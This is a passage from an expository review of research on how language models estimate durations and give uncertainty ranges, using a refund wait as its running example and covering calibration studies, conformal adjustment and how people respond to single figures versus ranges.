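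Both experiments used imaginary cases that did not change while people thought about them. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (Orr, 2025) examined 401 forecasts in which 39 people predicted when the Omicron wave of COVID-19 would peak in Virginia. The forecasters could look up the daily case counts and revise their forecasts as often as they liked.

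The ideal guesser is harder to reconcile with repeated forecasts. Orr imagines a train passenger who keeps saying that the journey will last 50 minutes. At minute 41, that answer fits a prior with a median of 50 minutes. At minute 49, it fits only a prior with a median of 32, as though the passenger had learned that the line is much faster. If the prior stays the same, the predicted length has to rise as the journey continues. Orr's forecasters did something in between. When their predicted peak was less than five days away, their forecasts began to imply an oddly short prior, and most of the busiest forecasters then moved the date later.

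They also seemed to respond to the news. They moved their predicted peak earlier while cases were growing fastest and later when growth slowed. This makes sense because a virus that spreads fast runs out of people to infect sooner, but the ideal guesser doesn't use case counts. Orr calls these findings provisional, and they come from a single wave. Still, an assistant faces much the same task when a user returns every few days to ask about the same refund, and it needs to know more than how long past refunds took.

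### Recovering GPT-4's priors

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used chains of questions on GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. For life spans, they gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the answer, asked again with that age, and repeated this for 12 rounds. They ran 100 such chains for each kind of event and treated the 100 final answers as a sample from GPT-4's prior.

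To see why this works, write p(T) for the prior and suppose that the answers in one round already follow it. Drawing an elapsed time t at random between 0 and T gives pairs of t and T with density

p(T) × 1/T

Suppose the model answers the next question by picking a new total at random, giving each total its correct probability for that t. The new pairs of t and T then have the same density as the old ones, so the new answers also follow p(T). Chains that start elsewhere move towards this distribution, so the arbitrary starting age stops mattering. In practice this took about two rounds for life spans and eleven for film takings, which leaves little margin in a chain of 12.

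Zhu and Griffiths recovered GPT-4's priors for six of the nine kinds of event in the 2006 experiment, leaving out marriages, terms in Congress and time on hold. In all six, the most common values matched those that Lewandowsky and colleagues had recovered from people. The comparison is rough, because Zhu and Griffiths had only published graphs of the human results and judged the match by eye. For the reigns of pharaohs, GPT-4's distribution was closer to the historical one than people's was.

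They also used the method on events that haven't happened yet. GPT-4 often declined to give dates for such events when asked directly, but when they asked a chain of questions about successive steps, such as a colony on the Moon and then one on Mars, its median answer for the Mars colony was 2050. Its median for superhuman AI was 2042. These medians summarize the model's guesses and are no evidence of when either event will happen.

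The method assumes that the model picks its answers at random from a distribution. A model might instead always give its best guess, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a way to tell which of the two a model is doing. The difference is large. Suppose a model has exactly the right Erlang prior for pharaohs, with β at 9.34 years, but always answers with the median, t + β ln 2. On average t is half the previous answer, so the average answer, m, settles where

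m = m/2 + β ln 2

This gives an m of about 13 years, when the true average is about 19, and the answers would have only about a third of the true spread. A model that always gives its best guess would therefore seem to have a prior that is too short and much too narrow, even if it knew everything about pharaohs.

### Estimates of how long people take

Other tests compare a model's estimates with how long individual tasks took. In November 2025, Anthropic published one that used 1,000 software tickets, each a short description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. The developers had estimated how long each ticket would take and then recorded the actual time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only the title and description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, where 1 means the tickets were all in the right order and 0 means the order was no better than random. The developers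 scored 0.50, although they knew the code and had seen how long similar tickets took.

Anthropic calls Claude's estimates "only slightly worse" than the developers', which is fair for the order of the tickets. The gap is wider on the logarithms of the times, which also reflect how much longer one ticket takes than another. The correlation on logarithms is 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Squaring these figures shows that Claude's estimates account for 21% of the variation and the developers' for 45%. Showing Claude ten tickets with their true times hardly helped, raising the correlation on logarithms to 0.48 but lowering the rank correlation to 0.39.

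METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported a higher correlation in February 2026. One of its researchers had GPT-5 read condensed records of coding sessions with Claude and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. GPT-5's estimates were mostly longer than those of METR's staff, but typically within a factor of two to three. The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83.

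This does not show that GPT-5 predicts better than the developers in Anthropic's test. GPT-5 could see the finished code, while the developers had to estimate before starting. METR also compared GPT-5's estimates with staff estimates rather than measured times, so any mistake they shared would not show up. With only 34 human estimates, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9.

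In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how many minutes an expert would need for various tasks, and included reference points in the prompt to set the scale. One set of tasks, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 software problems that people had sorted into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The models' estimates for problems in the longer bands were too similar to tell those bands apart. On Cybench, a collection of competition security puzzles, both models got the order broadly right but gave times that were consistently too long. Part of that error may come from a mismatch of reference classes, because Cybench records how long the first team took to solve each puzzle, and the fastest team in a competition is quicker than a typical expert.

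Liu and colleagues got better results by inferring how hard each task was from which models failed at it, instead of asking for estimates. They then converted difficulty into time using 170 tasks for which METR had human times. For 92.3% of the Cybench tasks they examined, the result was between half and double the recorded time. A model's successes and failures can thus provide information about durations that its stated estimates lack. This method can't be used for refunds, because chatbots don't process tax returns.

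People also misjudge how long tasks take. A professional with investment banking experience expected the finance tasks in *FrontierFinance* (2026) to take 8 to 16 hours each, and 12.5 on average. The analysts who did them took 6.5 to 35 hours, and over 18 on average. The professional had pictured efficient work on familiar procedures, while the analysts had to follow detailed rules that someone else had written.

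### Why estimates bunch together

In Anthropic's test, Claude overestimated short tickets and underestimated long ones, and its estimates varied much less than the developers' did. *AgentTime* (2026) measures this tendency with a *compression exponent*, the slope c in

log(estimate) = a + c × log(actual time)

If the exponent c is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets an estimate ten times as long. If c is 0.2, the estimate is only about 1.6 times as long. Estimates can still be wrong when c is 1. For example, someone who always guesses double the true time has a c of 1.

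Compression is the right response when a guesser knows little about each case. Suppose someone knows how long software tickets take in general but nothing about the one at hand. Their best answer is the same typical figure for every ticket, which gives an exponent of 0. They will overestimate all the short tickets and underestimate all the long ones, but no other rule would do better.

The same reasoning gives a benchmark for guessers who know something. If r is the correlation between a guesser's estimates and the true times, both on the log scale, and the guesser makes the best possible use of the available information, then

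c = r²

Claude's correlation of 0.46 gives an ideal exponent of 0.21, and the developers' 0.67 gives 0.45. So Claude's estimates should vary less than the developers' simply because it had less information about the tickets. Stretching them to match the spread of the true times would increase its average error.

Compression is a real fault when the model has information and fails to use it. Suppose the user waiting on day 21 for a refund, where the overall median is 14 days, says which kind of refund it is. An assistant whose estimates were proportional to each kind's median raised to the power 0.2 would say about 12 days for a routine refund instead of 7, and about 19 for one under review instead of 62. The ideal exponent here is 1, because the estimates are compared with the median for each kind, and luck in individual cases averages out. None of these tests makes that comparison, so they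 can't show how much of the models' compression is sensible caution.

It is easier to judge whether models' estimates are generally too long or too short. Anthropic found that Claude's estimates were more often too long than too short. METR also found overestimates, as did Liu and colleagues. Not knowing the details of individual cases doesn't explain this, because a guesser who knew only the typical duration would still be right on average.

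### How long a model's own work takes

Models overestimate most when asked how long their own tasks will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four models 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or summarizing a text. Before each task, the model had to estimate how many seconds it would take. The tasks actually took between 1 and 90 seconds.

| Model | Median of estimate divided by actual time | Correlation with actual time |
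| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

Garikaparthi summarizes the results as overestimates of 4 to 7 times, but that range applies only to the two OpenAI models. The two small open models' estimates were too low and had no reliable relationship to the true times.

The most likely explanation is that the models were using durations for people. Their training text contains many remarks about how long people take to write a program, but few about how fast a particular model runs. The models also couldn't work out their own speed, because the same 200 tokens (the word fragments in which models write) might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another, and nothing in the prompt showed which machine they were running on.

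The models were better at ranking tasks by duration. With randomly chosen pairs, they nearly always picked the task that would take longer. Garikaparthi then selected 26 harder pairs, and the models were right on about half of them. In 11 of these pairs, the task labeled harder was quicker, and GPT-5 picked correctly only twice. That suggests GPT-5 was judging duration by difficulty, although 11 pairs is a small sample and the other three models got about half of them right.

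*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, the first report from the project behind AgentTime, tested coding agents, which can work on their own for hours. In one experiment, each agent received a compiled program and its documentation and had to rewrite the program from scratch. Before starting, the agent had to estimate how many minutes it would need.

| Agent | Average estimate | Average actual time | Estimates within 1.5 times of actual | Compression exponent |
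| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 99 minutes | 85 minutes | 64% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 72 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 1% | 0.19 |

Claude seems far better calibrated than GPT-5.5 mostly because of luck. Both agents predicted roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, and Claude's runs happened to take about that long. When Claude finished a run in under 25 minutes, it overestimated by as much as GPT-5.5 did on the same task.

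*AgentTime* concludes that both agents can tell how long such tasks usually take, but not how long a particular run will take. The first claim is too generous to GPT-5.5, whose typical estimate of an hour and a half was four times as long as its typical run in Codex. That estimate might be fair for some other class of programmers or programs.

Later tests used newer models and 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks. On successful runs, Anthropic's Fable 5 overestimated its time by a factor of 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 9.9. The errors were worst on short tasks, and the forecasts were about right for some tasks of several hours. When the agents could read a program's documentation or try the program before estimating, their forecasts were no more accurate, and Sol's became longer. This looks like the harmful kind of compression, in which a model has information about the case but doesn't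 use it.

Agents did much better at reporting how long a finished run had taken. Those with a clock were right almost every time. Those without a clock but with their usual tools were off by only a few percentage points, because they could work out the answer from the many dates and timings in their records. When the researchers removed every mention of time from the records, the errors doubled.

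### Wording that changes the reference class

The same project asked Fable 5 and Sol, in 4,100 separate sessions, how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional", keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Both models estimated that the human would take three to four times longer than they would themselves, and that another AI agent would take slightly longer than they would.

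To check whether any change in wording would have this effect, the researchers also replaced "complete" with "finish", which changed the estimates by 11% for Fable and 7% for Sol. Replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed them by only 3%. Anthropic had found something similar in its own study, where estimates for "an employee with appropriate skills" and for a competent "human worker" had a correlation of 0.89. The percentages are better evidence that synonyms make little difference, because the correlation could be high even if one wording doubled every estimate.

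Changing who does the task changes the reference class and can greatly change the estimate. For rewriting a program called LuaJIT, Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes, or about two years of full-time work, for a human. Sol estimated 240 minutes for itself and 250,000 for a human. When asked how long a typical professional would take, the models sometimes named the program's original author, treating the question as one about that person's career.

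Both models' estimates implied that they were no faster than people on short tasks but about ten times as fast on long ones. Most of this can't be checked, because nobody timed people on the same tasks. But the models' estimates of their own times were too long, so a model's estimate that it is four times as fast as a professional is little evidence of how fast either one is.

A model could just as easily switch between groups of past cases when answering questions about refunds. "How long do refunds take?" is about all refunds, while "I filed three weeks ago, how much longer?" is about only those still outstanding. If the user writes "my refund is stuck", a model might answer for refunds under review and say two months, even though most of the refunds outstanding on day 21 in the invented example are routine. "Stuck" shows that the user is frustrated, but it may not be evidence that the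 tax office is reviewing the refund.

A duration mentioned in the question may also affect the answer. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* describes a shared online environment where several AI agents work together. After one agent had stated how long something took, the next agent's guess was typically within 2 minutes of the stated time, compared with 19 minutes in similar situations without such a statement. In one case, two agents in turn repeated another agent's claim of "80+ minutes" when the true time was 74. Similarly, a user who mentions that a friend's refund took six weeks might pull an assistant's estimate towards six weeks.

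### A test with refunds in it

None of these studies asked a model about a refund, a repair or a recovery. The closest questions are about cake baking times, in Zhu and Griffiths's chains, and nearly all the tests that compare estimates with outcomes concern software. A model may well know more about refunds than about its own speed, because tax offices publish processing times and people discuss their refunds online. Both sources are biased, though, because official figures tend to leave out the slow cases and people who post about a refund are often still waiting for it.

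For a better test, researchers could obtain records of a few hundred cases each from a tax office, a repair chain and a physiotherapy clinic, all more recent than the model's training data. For each case, they would give the model the facts a user would probably mention and ask how much longer the case will take.

If the model's estimates are good medians, about half the cases in each class will end sooner than estimated. With 400 cases, the measured share would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. If the waits were exponential and the model's estimates were double the true median, the error would be easy to detect, because 75% of the cases would end before the estimated time.

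The researchers should also vary what the user mentions. When a user adds that the return is under review, the model's estimate should rise about as much as the recorded median does. This test would distinguish a model that compresses its estimates because it lacks information from one that has the information but doesn't use it. Changing "refund" to "repayment" should barely change the estimate.

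Asking about the same case on several days would test whether the model's estimates reflect the shape of the distribution as well as its median. In the invented refund example, the correct median rises as the wait goes on, but a model that had learned only about routine refunds would answer 7 days each time. A model that had only memorized the tax office's 21-day figure might predict on day 21 that the refund was about to arrive, and have no estimate to give on day 42.

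Finally, the researchers should run the test both with and without web search. An assistant that can find current processing times doesn't need to remember them, just as the coding agents hardly needed a sense of time once they had a clock. It would still have to recognize which published figure applies to the user.

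## Whether the ranges models give are wide enough

A model can estimate the typical refund wait accurately and still give ranges that are too narrow. If its 80% ranges contain the true wait only half the time, and the other waits fall above and below the range equally often, a user who plans around the upper end will wait longer than planned in one case in four instead of one in ten. Researchers test for this by measuring *coverage*, the share of a model's ranges that contain the true answer.

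### Estimates in powers of ten

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of 1,000 rough-estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the answer is 10 to the power of 13. For each question, the model had to give the lowest and highest plausible power of ten at a confidence level such as 90% or 99%. The researchers tested small, cheap models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 500 of the questions and used the other 500 to work out a correction.

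On average, the 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Rounding to whole powers of ten can't explain the shortfall, because it should make ranges contain the answer more often than their stated level. Mistakes in the answer key might explain some of it.

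Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a reasonable distribution for the answer but has access to only a slice of it on each attempt, so it misses the tails. If the slice holds 65% of the distribution and the model reports the middle 99% of that slice, the range will contain the true answer 64% of the time. A 90% range will contain it 59% of the time, and coverage can't exceed 65%, whatever level the user requests. Because the slice falls in a different place on each attempt, a user could recover a 90% range by asking many times, then taking the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends.

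One result supports this account. When the researchers built ranges from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible answer, instead of using the ranges it wrote, coverage rose to between 85% and 90%. The probabilities evidently reflected more uncertainty than the written ranges did. But coverage would also be flat if the model wrote much the same range whatever confidence level the prompt requested. Each coverage figure could be off by about four percentage points, so the data can't reliably distinguish the two explanations.

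### Distributions for unpublished averages

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models for a whole distribution instead of a range. It used 178 statistics, mostly averages, from databases about American health, jobs and company funding. Many combined randomly chosen conditions, as in the average weight of adults who have diabetes and take medication for depression, so the answers were unlikely to appear in the models' training text. For each statistic, the model chose a normal, log-normal or beta distribution and set its parameters.

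The researchers then compared o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a simple statistical method that used only five random records from the group in question. Their score penalized distributions that were far from the truth or needlessly spread out. The model's penalty was 2.4 times the simple method's for jobs, 1.2 times for health and about equal for company funding. Still, starting with the model's distribution and adding the five records gave a better estimate than the records alone about 70% of the time.

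The models were too confident about health and company funding but not confident enough about jobs. Renda and colleagues tried asking for the parameters directly, for five percentiles, or for a mean and standard deviation, and they also varied the reasoning effort and the general instructions. None of these changes made much difference for either of the two models they tested.

These OpenEstimate prompts covered the model's uncertainty about an average, not how much individual cases differ. With the invented refund figures, a model might correctly estimate that refunds take 18 days on average, give or take a day, but the 80% range for one newly filed return is 1 to 34 days. If a model gave users the range for the average instead, it would be far too narrow, and OpenEstimate wouldn't detect the mistake.

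### Tests of newer models

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) put 400 similar questions to eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 43%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 10%. More reasoning widened the ranges, but across all the models it did not reliably make them more likely to contain the true value.

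Forecasts of single future events are closer to what a waiting user needs. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, had models predict 1,000 numbers that appeared in the news between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. They used only models whose training data ended before September and gave them a search tool limited to earlier articles. They asked for ranges that would contain the true number 90% of the time, but none of the 11 models achieved this. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79%, GPT-5.4 reached 75%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 62%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

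When the prompt didn't specify a confidence level, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. People who ask about refunds never specify one. An assistant should therefore aim for a particular level when it works out a range, even if it follows OpenAI's advice not to mention the level to the user.

Searching for information improved the news forecasts, especially for weaker models, but it made estimates worse overall in a small trial by Hobor and colleagues. The statistics used in that trial don't appear in any published source, so a search could find only figures for other groups. An assistant runs the same risk if it looks up the time for all refunds and builds a narrow range around it for a user whose return is under review.

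Wide ranges can also miss the true value. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models predicted how well various algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the real uncertainty, yet seven of the eight models did worse than randomly chosen ranges because their ranges were in the wrong place. *CausalDS* (2026) also found that 95% ranges contained the true value less than 95% of the time for every model tested, though each run had at most 34 ranges.

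Evidence on the latest models mostly concerns confidence in single answers rather than ranges. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was highly overconfident about which of 100 open mathematical conjectures it could settle. But the model had picked problems on which it gave itself at least an even chance, which favours problems whose difficulty it has underestimated. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) found GPT-5 slightly underconfident on medical multiple-choice questions. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), another multiple-choice test, newer models were not always better calibrated. When models gave ranges in the 2026 tests, they were still overconfident, but how overconfident they were depended heavily on the subject and the model.

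### How long people live

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a real duration, the human lifespan. Each model was given a person's sex and current age, then estimated the age at death and the chance that this estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The researchers calculated the true chance from official American life tables, excluding deaths before the person's current age.

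Overall, the models' confidence changed too little with the width of the range. It averaged 34% for guesses within one year, where the true chance was 10%, and 81% for guesses within 20 years, where the true chance was 92%. Average confidence was much closer to accuracy for reasoning models than for chat models. The five reasoning models were 53.5% confident on average and right 54.2% of the time, while the six chat models were 66.5% confident and right 52.8% of the time.

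This is the most encouraging result for duration ranges, but life spans are an unusually easy case. Official tables cover them in detail, and those tables may have been in the models' training data. No equally well-known table shows how long tax reviews take. Judging someone else's range is also a different task from producing one.

### Correcting ranges with past errors

If a model's ranges are consistently too narrow, one can measure the shortfall and widen them. *Conformal adjustment* does this using questions whose answers are now known.

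Suppose an assistant gave 80% ranges for nine refunds that have now arrived. For each one, take the distance from the middle of the range to the true wait and divide it by half the range's width. A result below 1 means the range contained the true wait, and a result of 2 means it needed to be twice as wide. In order, the nine results are

0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 1.6, 2.5, 4.0

The original ranges were right five times out of nine. The correction multiplies the width of every new range by the eighth result, 2.5, and keeps the same midpoint. For example, a range of 10 to 18 days becomes 4 to 24 days.

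The stretched range needs to cover eight of the nine past cases, or 89%, to have an 80% chance of containing the true wait. If the next refund is like the others, its result is equally likely to fall into any of the ten gaps below, between and above the nine past results, and eight of those gaps lie below 2.5.

For an 80% range based on n past cases, one uses the result whose rank is 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up. *Modelling Territorial Dynamics through Statistical Mechanics* (2025) notes that if this rank is higher than n, the adjustment must be infinite. An 80% range therefore needs at least four past cases, and a 95% range needs at least 19, slightly more than the 15 that Hobor and colleagues recommend. If the original ranges were too wide, the same procedure narrows them.

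Epstein and colleagues widened every range by moving both ends outward by a fixed number of powers of ten. This brought coverage close to the stated level for all three commercial models they tested. It also improved the interval score, which penalizes both width and misses, by 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level, so the reduction in misses outweighed the added width.

However, the corrected ranges can be very wide. Hobor and colleagues say that their ranges had to grow by a factor of two to five, but their formula implies four to ten, because the new range reaches two to five times the original width on each side of the estimate. Even at a factor of four, "10 to 18 days" would become "any time in the next 30 days".

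### Right on average, wrong for reviewed refunds

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, prove that this kind of adjustment works for distributions of any shape if the past and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The guarantee applies to the average over all cases, so the adjustment can still fail badly for a particular group.

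In the invented refund example, suppose a model gives everyone who has just filed the range for routine refunds, 1 to 23 days. A conformal adjustment that moves both ends outward equally needs only about 14 hours at each end to raise coverage from 74% to 80%.

| Range given | Routine refunds | Refunds under review | Everyone who has just filed | Everyone still waiting on day 21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
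| 1 to 23 days | 80% | 21% | 74% | 56% |
| The same with 14 hours added at each end | 86% | 23% | 80% | 60% |

The adjustment meets its overall target by covering more routine refunds than it needs to, and it barely helps people under review. A company that checked only the overall figure would think the problem was solved.

The last column shows what happens when new cases differ from past ones. If the assistant learns its adjustment from people who have just filed and applies it to people who have waited 21 days, coverage drops to 60%, because 42% of the second group are under review. Coverage would also drop, but more slowly, if the tax office began reviewing more returns. With 20% under review instead of 10%, coverage for new filers would be 74%.

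One remedy is to adjust the range separately for each kind of case. For returns under review, the same method would extend the range to between 0 and 145 days, which contains 80% of them. But this requires enough past cases of each kind and a user who knows which kind theirs is. *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression* (2021) trains a model to make coverage more even across cases before adjusting the ranges. Such training can only use differences that appear in the data, and a user who has heard nothing from the tax office may give the assistant no sign that their return is under review.

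### Testing ranges for waits

None of these tests required a model to give a range for how long something like a refund or a repair would take. The test of medians proposed earlier could fill this gap if researchers also asked models for 80% ranges.

A test of whether a model's ranges are wide enough should include only cases that were still open when the model made its prediction, as *Dynamic prediction intervals for survival times* (2026) does in its simulations. The paper also checks the two ends of each range separately. This matters for waits because a late refund usually does more harm than an early one.

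Researchers should report coverage separately for each class and each elapsed time. If only 40 of 400 refunds were under review, the measured coverage for that group could be off by 12 percentage points, so researchers should collect extra refunds under review. They should also compare the model's ranges with ranges taken straight from published processing times, because the model adds nothing if its ranges have to be wider to reach the same coverage.

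An easier first step would be to ask coding agents to forecast their own running times as ranges. *AgentTime* already has measured times for 222 tasks, but it asked only for single figures. Forecasts from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were typically off by a factor of 2.6, and on average they were about 1.3 times the actual time. If the model's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a forecast of 15 minutes needs an 80% range of roughly 3 to 50 minutes. Researchers could check whether the model gives ranges close to that wide.

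For refunds, how the errors differ between routine and reviewed cases would matter as much as their size. If the assistant's ranges contained the actual wait 60% of the time for both kinds, even a large correction could be reliable once someone had measured it for each. If they contained it 86% of the time for one kind and 23% for the other, the assistant would first need to find out which kind of refund the user was waiting for, or give a separate range for each.

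## What people do with single figures and ranges

Even a well-calibrated range is little use if it makes people ignore the answer. Supporters of single figures fear that ranges will have this effect, and people's preference for narrow estimates gives some support to that fear. Supporters of ranges think people can cope with uncertainty and will plan better if they know about it. Psychologists have tested both claims, though mostly with sports results, statistics and buses rather than refunds.

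### Sounding unsure and giving a range

An adviser can express uncertainty by saying they are unsure ("I'm not sure, but maybe two weeks") or by including it in the estimate ("one to three weeks"). *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested both in 11 studies, in which 4,806 people received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. People gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but not to those who gave ranges or numerical probabilities. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one who gave uncertain advice.

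So an assistant asked about a car repair should probably say "one to three weeks" without adding "I can't be sure". But people can rate advice highly and still ignore it. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 further studies, with 17,615 participants, that measured what people did with the advice.

Participants first made their own prediction, such as the total points in a football game. They then saw a forecaster's best guess, such as 45 points. Half of them also saw a confidence interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the answer, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points. In ten of the studies, they chose whether to submit their own prediction or the forecaster's for a cash bonus. The table shows how often they chose the forecaster's in four of those studies.

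| What people predicted | Participants | Best guess alone | Best guess with interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points scored by a basketball team | 377 | 19% | 25% |
| Hits in a baseball game | 1,076 | 51% | 50% |
| Points scored in a football game | 3,842 | 30% | 33% |
| Other people's preferences | 1,959 | 35% | 41% |

In the other two studies, participants could revise their prediction, and the researchers calculated

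weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (advice − first prediction)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. For forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, including an interval with the advice raised the average weight from 0.48 to 0.52.

Overall, an interval made people about 3 percentage points more likely to follow the advice. The effect went in that direction in 11 of the 12 studies and was statistically significant in seven. The exception was the baseball study in the table, where the difference could easily be due to chance. The benefit is small, but it contradicts the fear that ranges put people off.

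These results seem to conflict with Yaniv and Foster's finding that people prefer narrow estimates. But the wide estimate in Yaniv and Foster's question about UN members was very wide and came without a best guess, while Gaertig and Simmons used moderate intervals and always included a best guess. "Probably about a week, though it could be anything from a day to a bit over three weeks" gives a central figure, as the advice in Gaertig and Simmons did. "2 to 129 days" is more like the UN estimate that people rejected.

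### Which people a range persuades

The interval had its clearest effect on people whose own prediction fell outside it. In the study of preferences, a 95% interval raised the share of these people who took the advice from 36% to 46%. Among people whose prediction was inside the interval, the share fell from 32% to 28%, which could be chance. The COVID-19 study showed the same pattern, but its drop among people whose prediction was inside the interval was statistically significant.

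A range may therefore work partly by showing people that their own guess is implausible. If so, "2 to 129 days" will correct hardly anyone, because it includes nearly every guess a user might have. "1 to 23 days if it's being processed normally" would correct someone who expects to wait two months for a routine refund. But many users have no guess when they ask, and these studies can't show how a range affects them.

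Intervals also made bad advice more persuasive. In one study, participants received randomly generated advice that was worse than their own predictions, yet adding an interval raised the share who followed it from 31% to 35%. In another, the interval had about the same effect whether the advice was good or random. People also followed advice equally often whether it came with a 75% interval or a wider 95% one. Ranges that are too narrow could therefore add as much to an assistant's influence as well-calibrated ones.

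### Trust before and after the outcome

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, compared ranges with verbal statements of uncertainty. They had 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate, 1,484,000 people. A second added a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, and a third said that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

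The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect. The numerical range lowered it by about a sixth of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant. This fits the 2018 experiments, since "somewhat higher or lower", like "not sure", expresses doubt without indicating how much. The comparison is therefore partly between vague and specific statements, and a precise verbal statement might lower trust less.

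In a second experiment, people who saw a range twice as wide as others did not judge the number to be more uncertain. Replacing "slightly higher or lower" with "a lot higher or lower" made no clear difference either. Without context, people may not know whether a range of 142,000 is wide for an unemployment figure. But most people know that four months is a long wait for a refund, so they may pay more attention to the width of a range given in days.

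These experiments measured trust before anyone could learn whether the estimate was right. In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns added a second stage in which the estimate turned out to be too optimistic. In December 2020, they told 2,165 UK residents about a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Some saw a single estimate of its effectiveness or its rate of serious side effects, and others also saw a confidence interval. Later in the survey, the researchers told them that the manufacturer had reported results at the bad end of that interval, such as a rate of serious side effects of 6 in 10,000 instead of 2 in 10,000.

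At first, the interval did not reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen an interval were more willing than people who had seen only the estimate. The result for safety was similar but not quite statistically significant. The interval did little to keep people's ratings of the vaccine from falling, so it mainly helped them stick to their plans. People who had seen an interval were also more likely to say the new results were as they had expected.

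A user who is told that a refund will take 14 days may decide on day 15 that the assistant was wrong. A user who was also given a well-calibrated 80% range will usually still be within it. Quoting a cautious wait, as in the emergency-department experiment, also makes users less likely to decide that the estimate was wrong, but it doesn't tell them the typical wait. The vaccine survey supports this argument only indirectly, because the disappointing news came minutes after the estimate and never fell outside the interval. If an assistant's 80% ranges contain the true wait only half the time, far more users will have a wait outside the range, which the survey did not test.

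### Deciding when to catch a bus

The most relevant experiments on everyday waits concern bus arrivals. In *When (ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) developed a display called a quantile dotplot. In a plot with 50 dots, each one represents a 2% chance that the bus will arrive at about the time shown, so a rider can count dots to estimate the chance of missing it. People estimated probabilities somewhat more consistently with dotplots than with smooth curves.

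*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people uncertainty led to better decisions. Its 408 participants made up to 40 choices about when to go to the bus stop, saw the result of each, and earned real money for good choices. In one scenario, they were watching television before meeting friends for brunch. Each minute at home earned 8 coins, each minute at brunch earned 14, and each minute at the stop cost 14.

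Staying at home for one more minute therefore gains 22 coins, 8 for the television and 14 for avoiding a minute at the stop. If the next bus comes 15 minutes later, missing the first one costs 15 minutes of brunch and adds 15 minutes of waiting, a loss of 28 × 15 = 420 coins. Staying is worthwhile as long as the chance that the bus comes in that minute is below

22 / 420 ≈ 5%

A rider with a 50-dot display should leave before the first minute that contains three or more dots. A single predicted time doesn't show which minute that is.

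By the final round, people with 50-dot displays earned 97% of what perfect decisions would have earned on average. That was 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted time, give or take about 3 points. Results also varied less among people with the dot displays. People who saw curves showing the chance that the bus was still to come did nearly as well.

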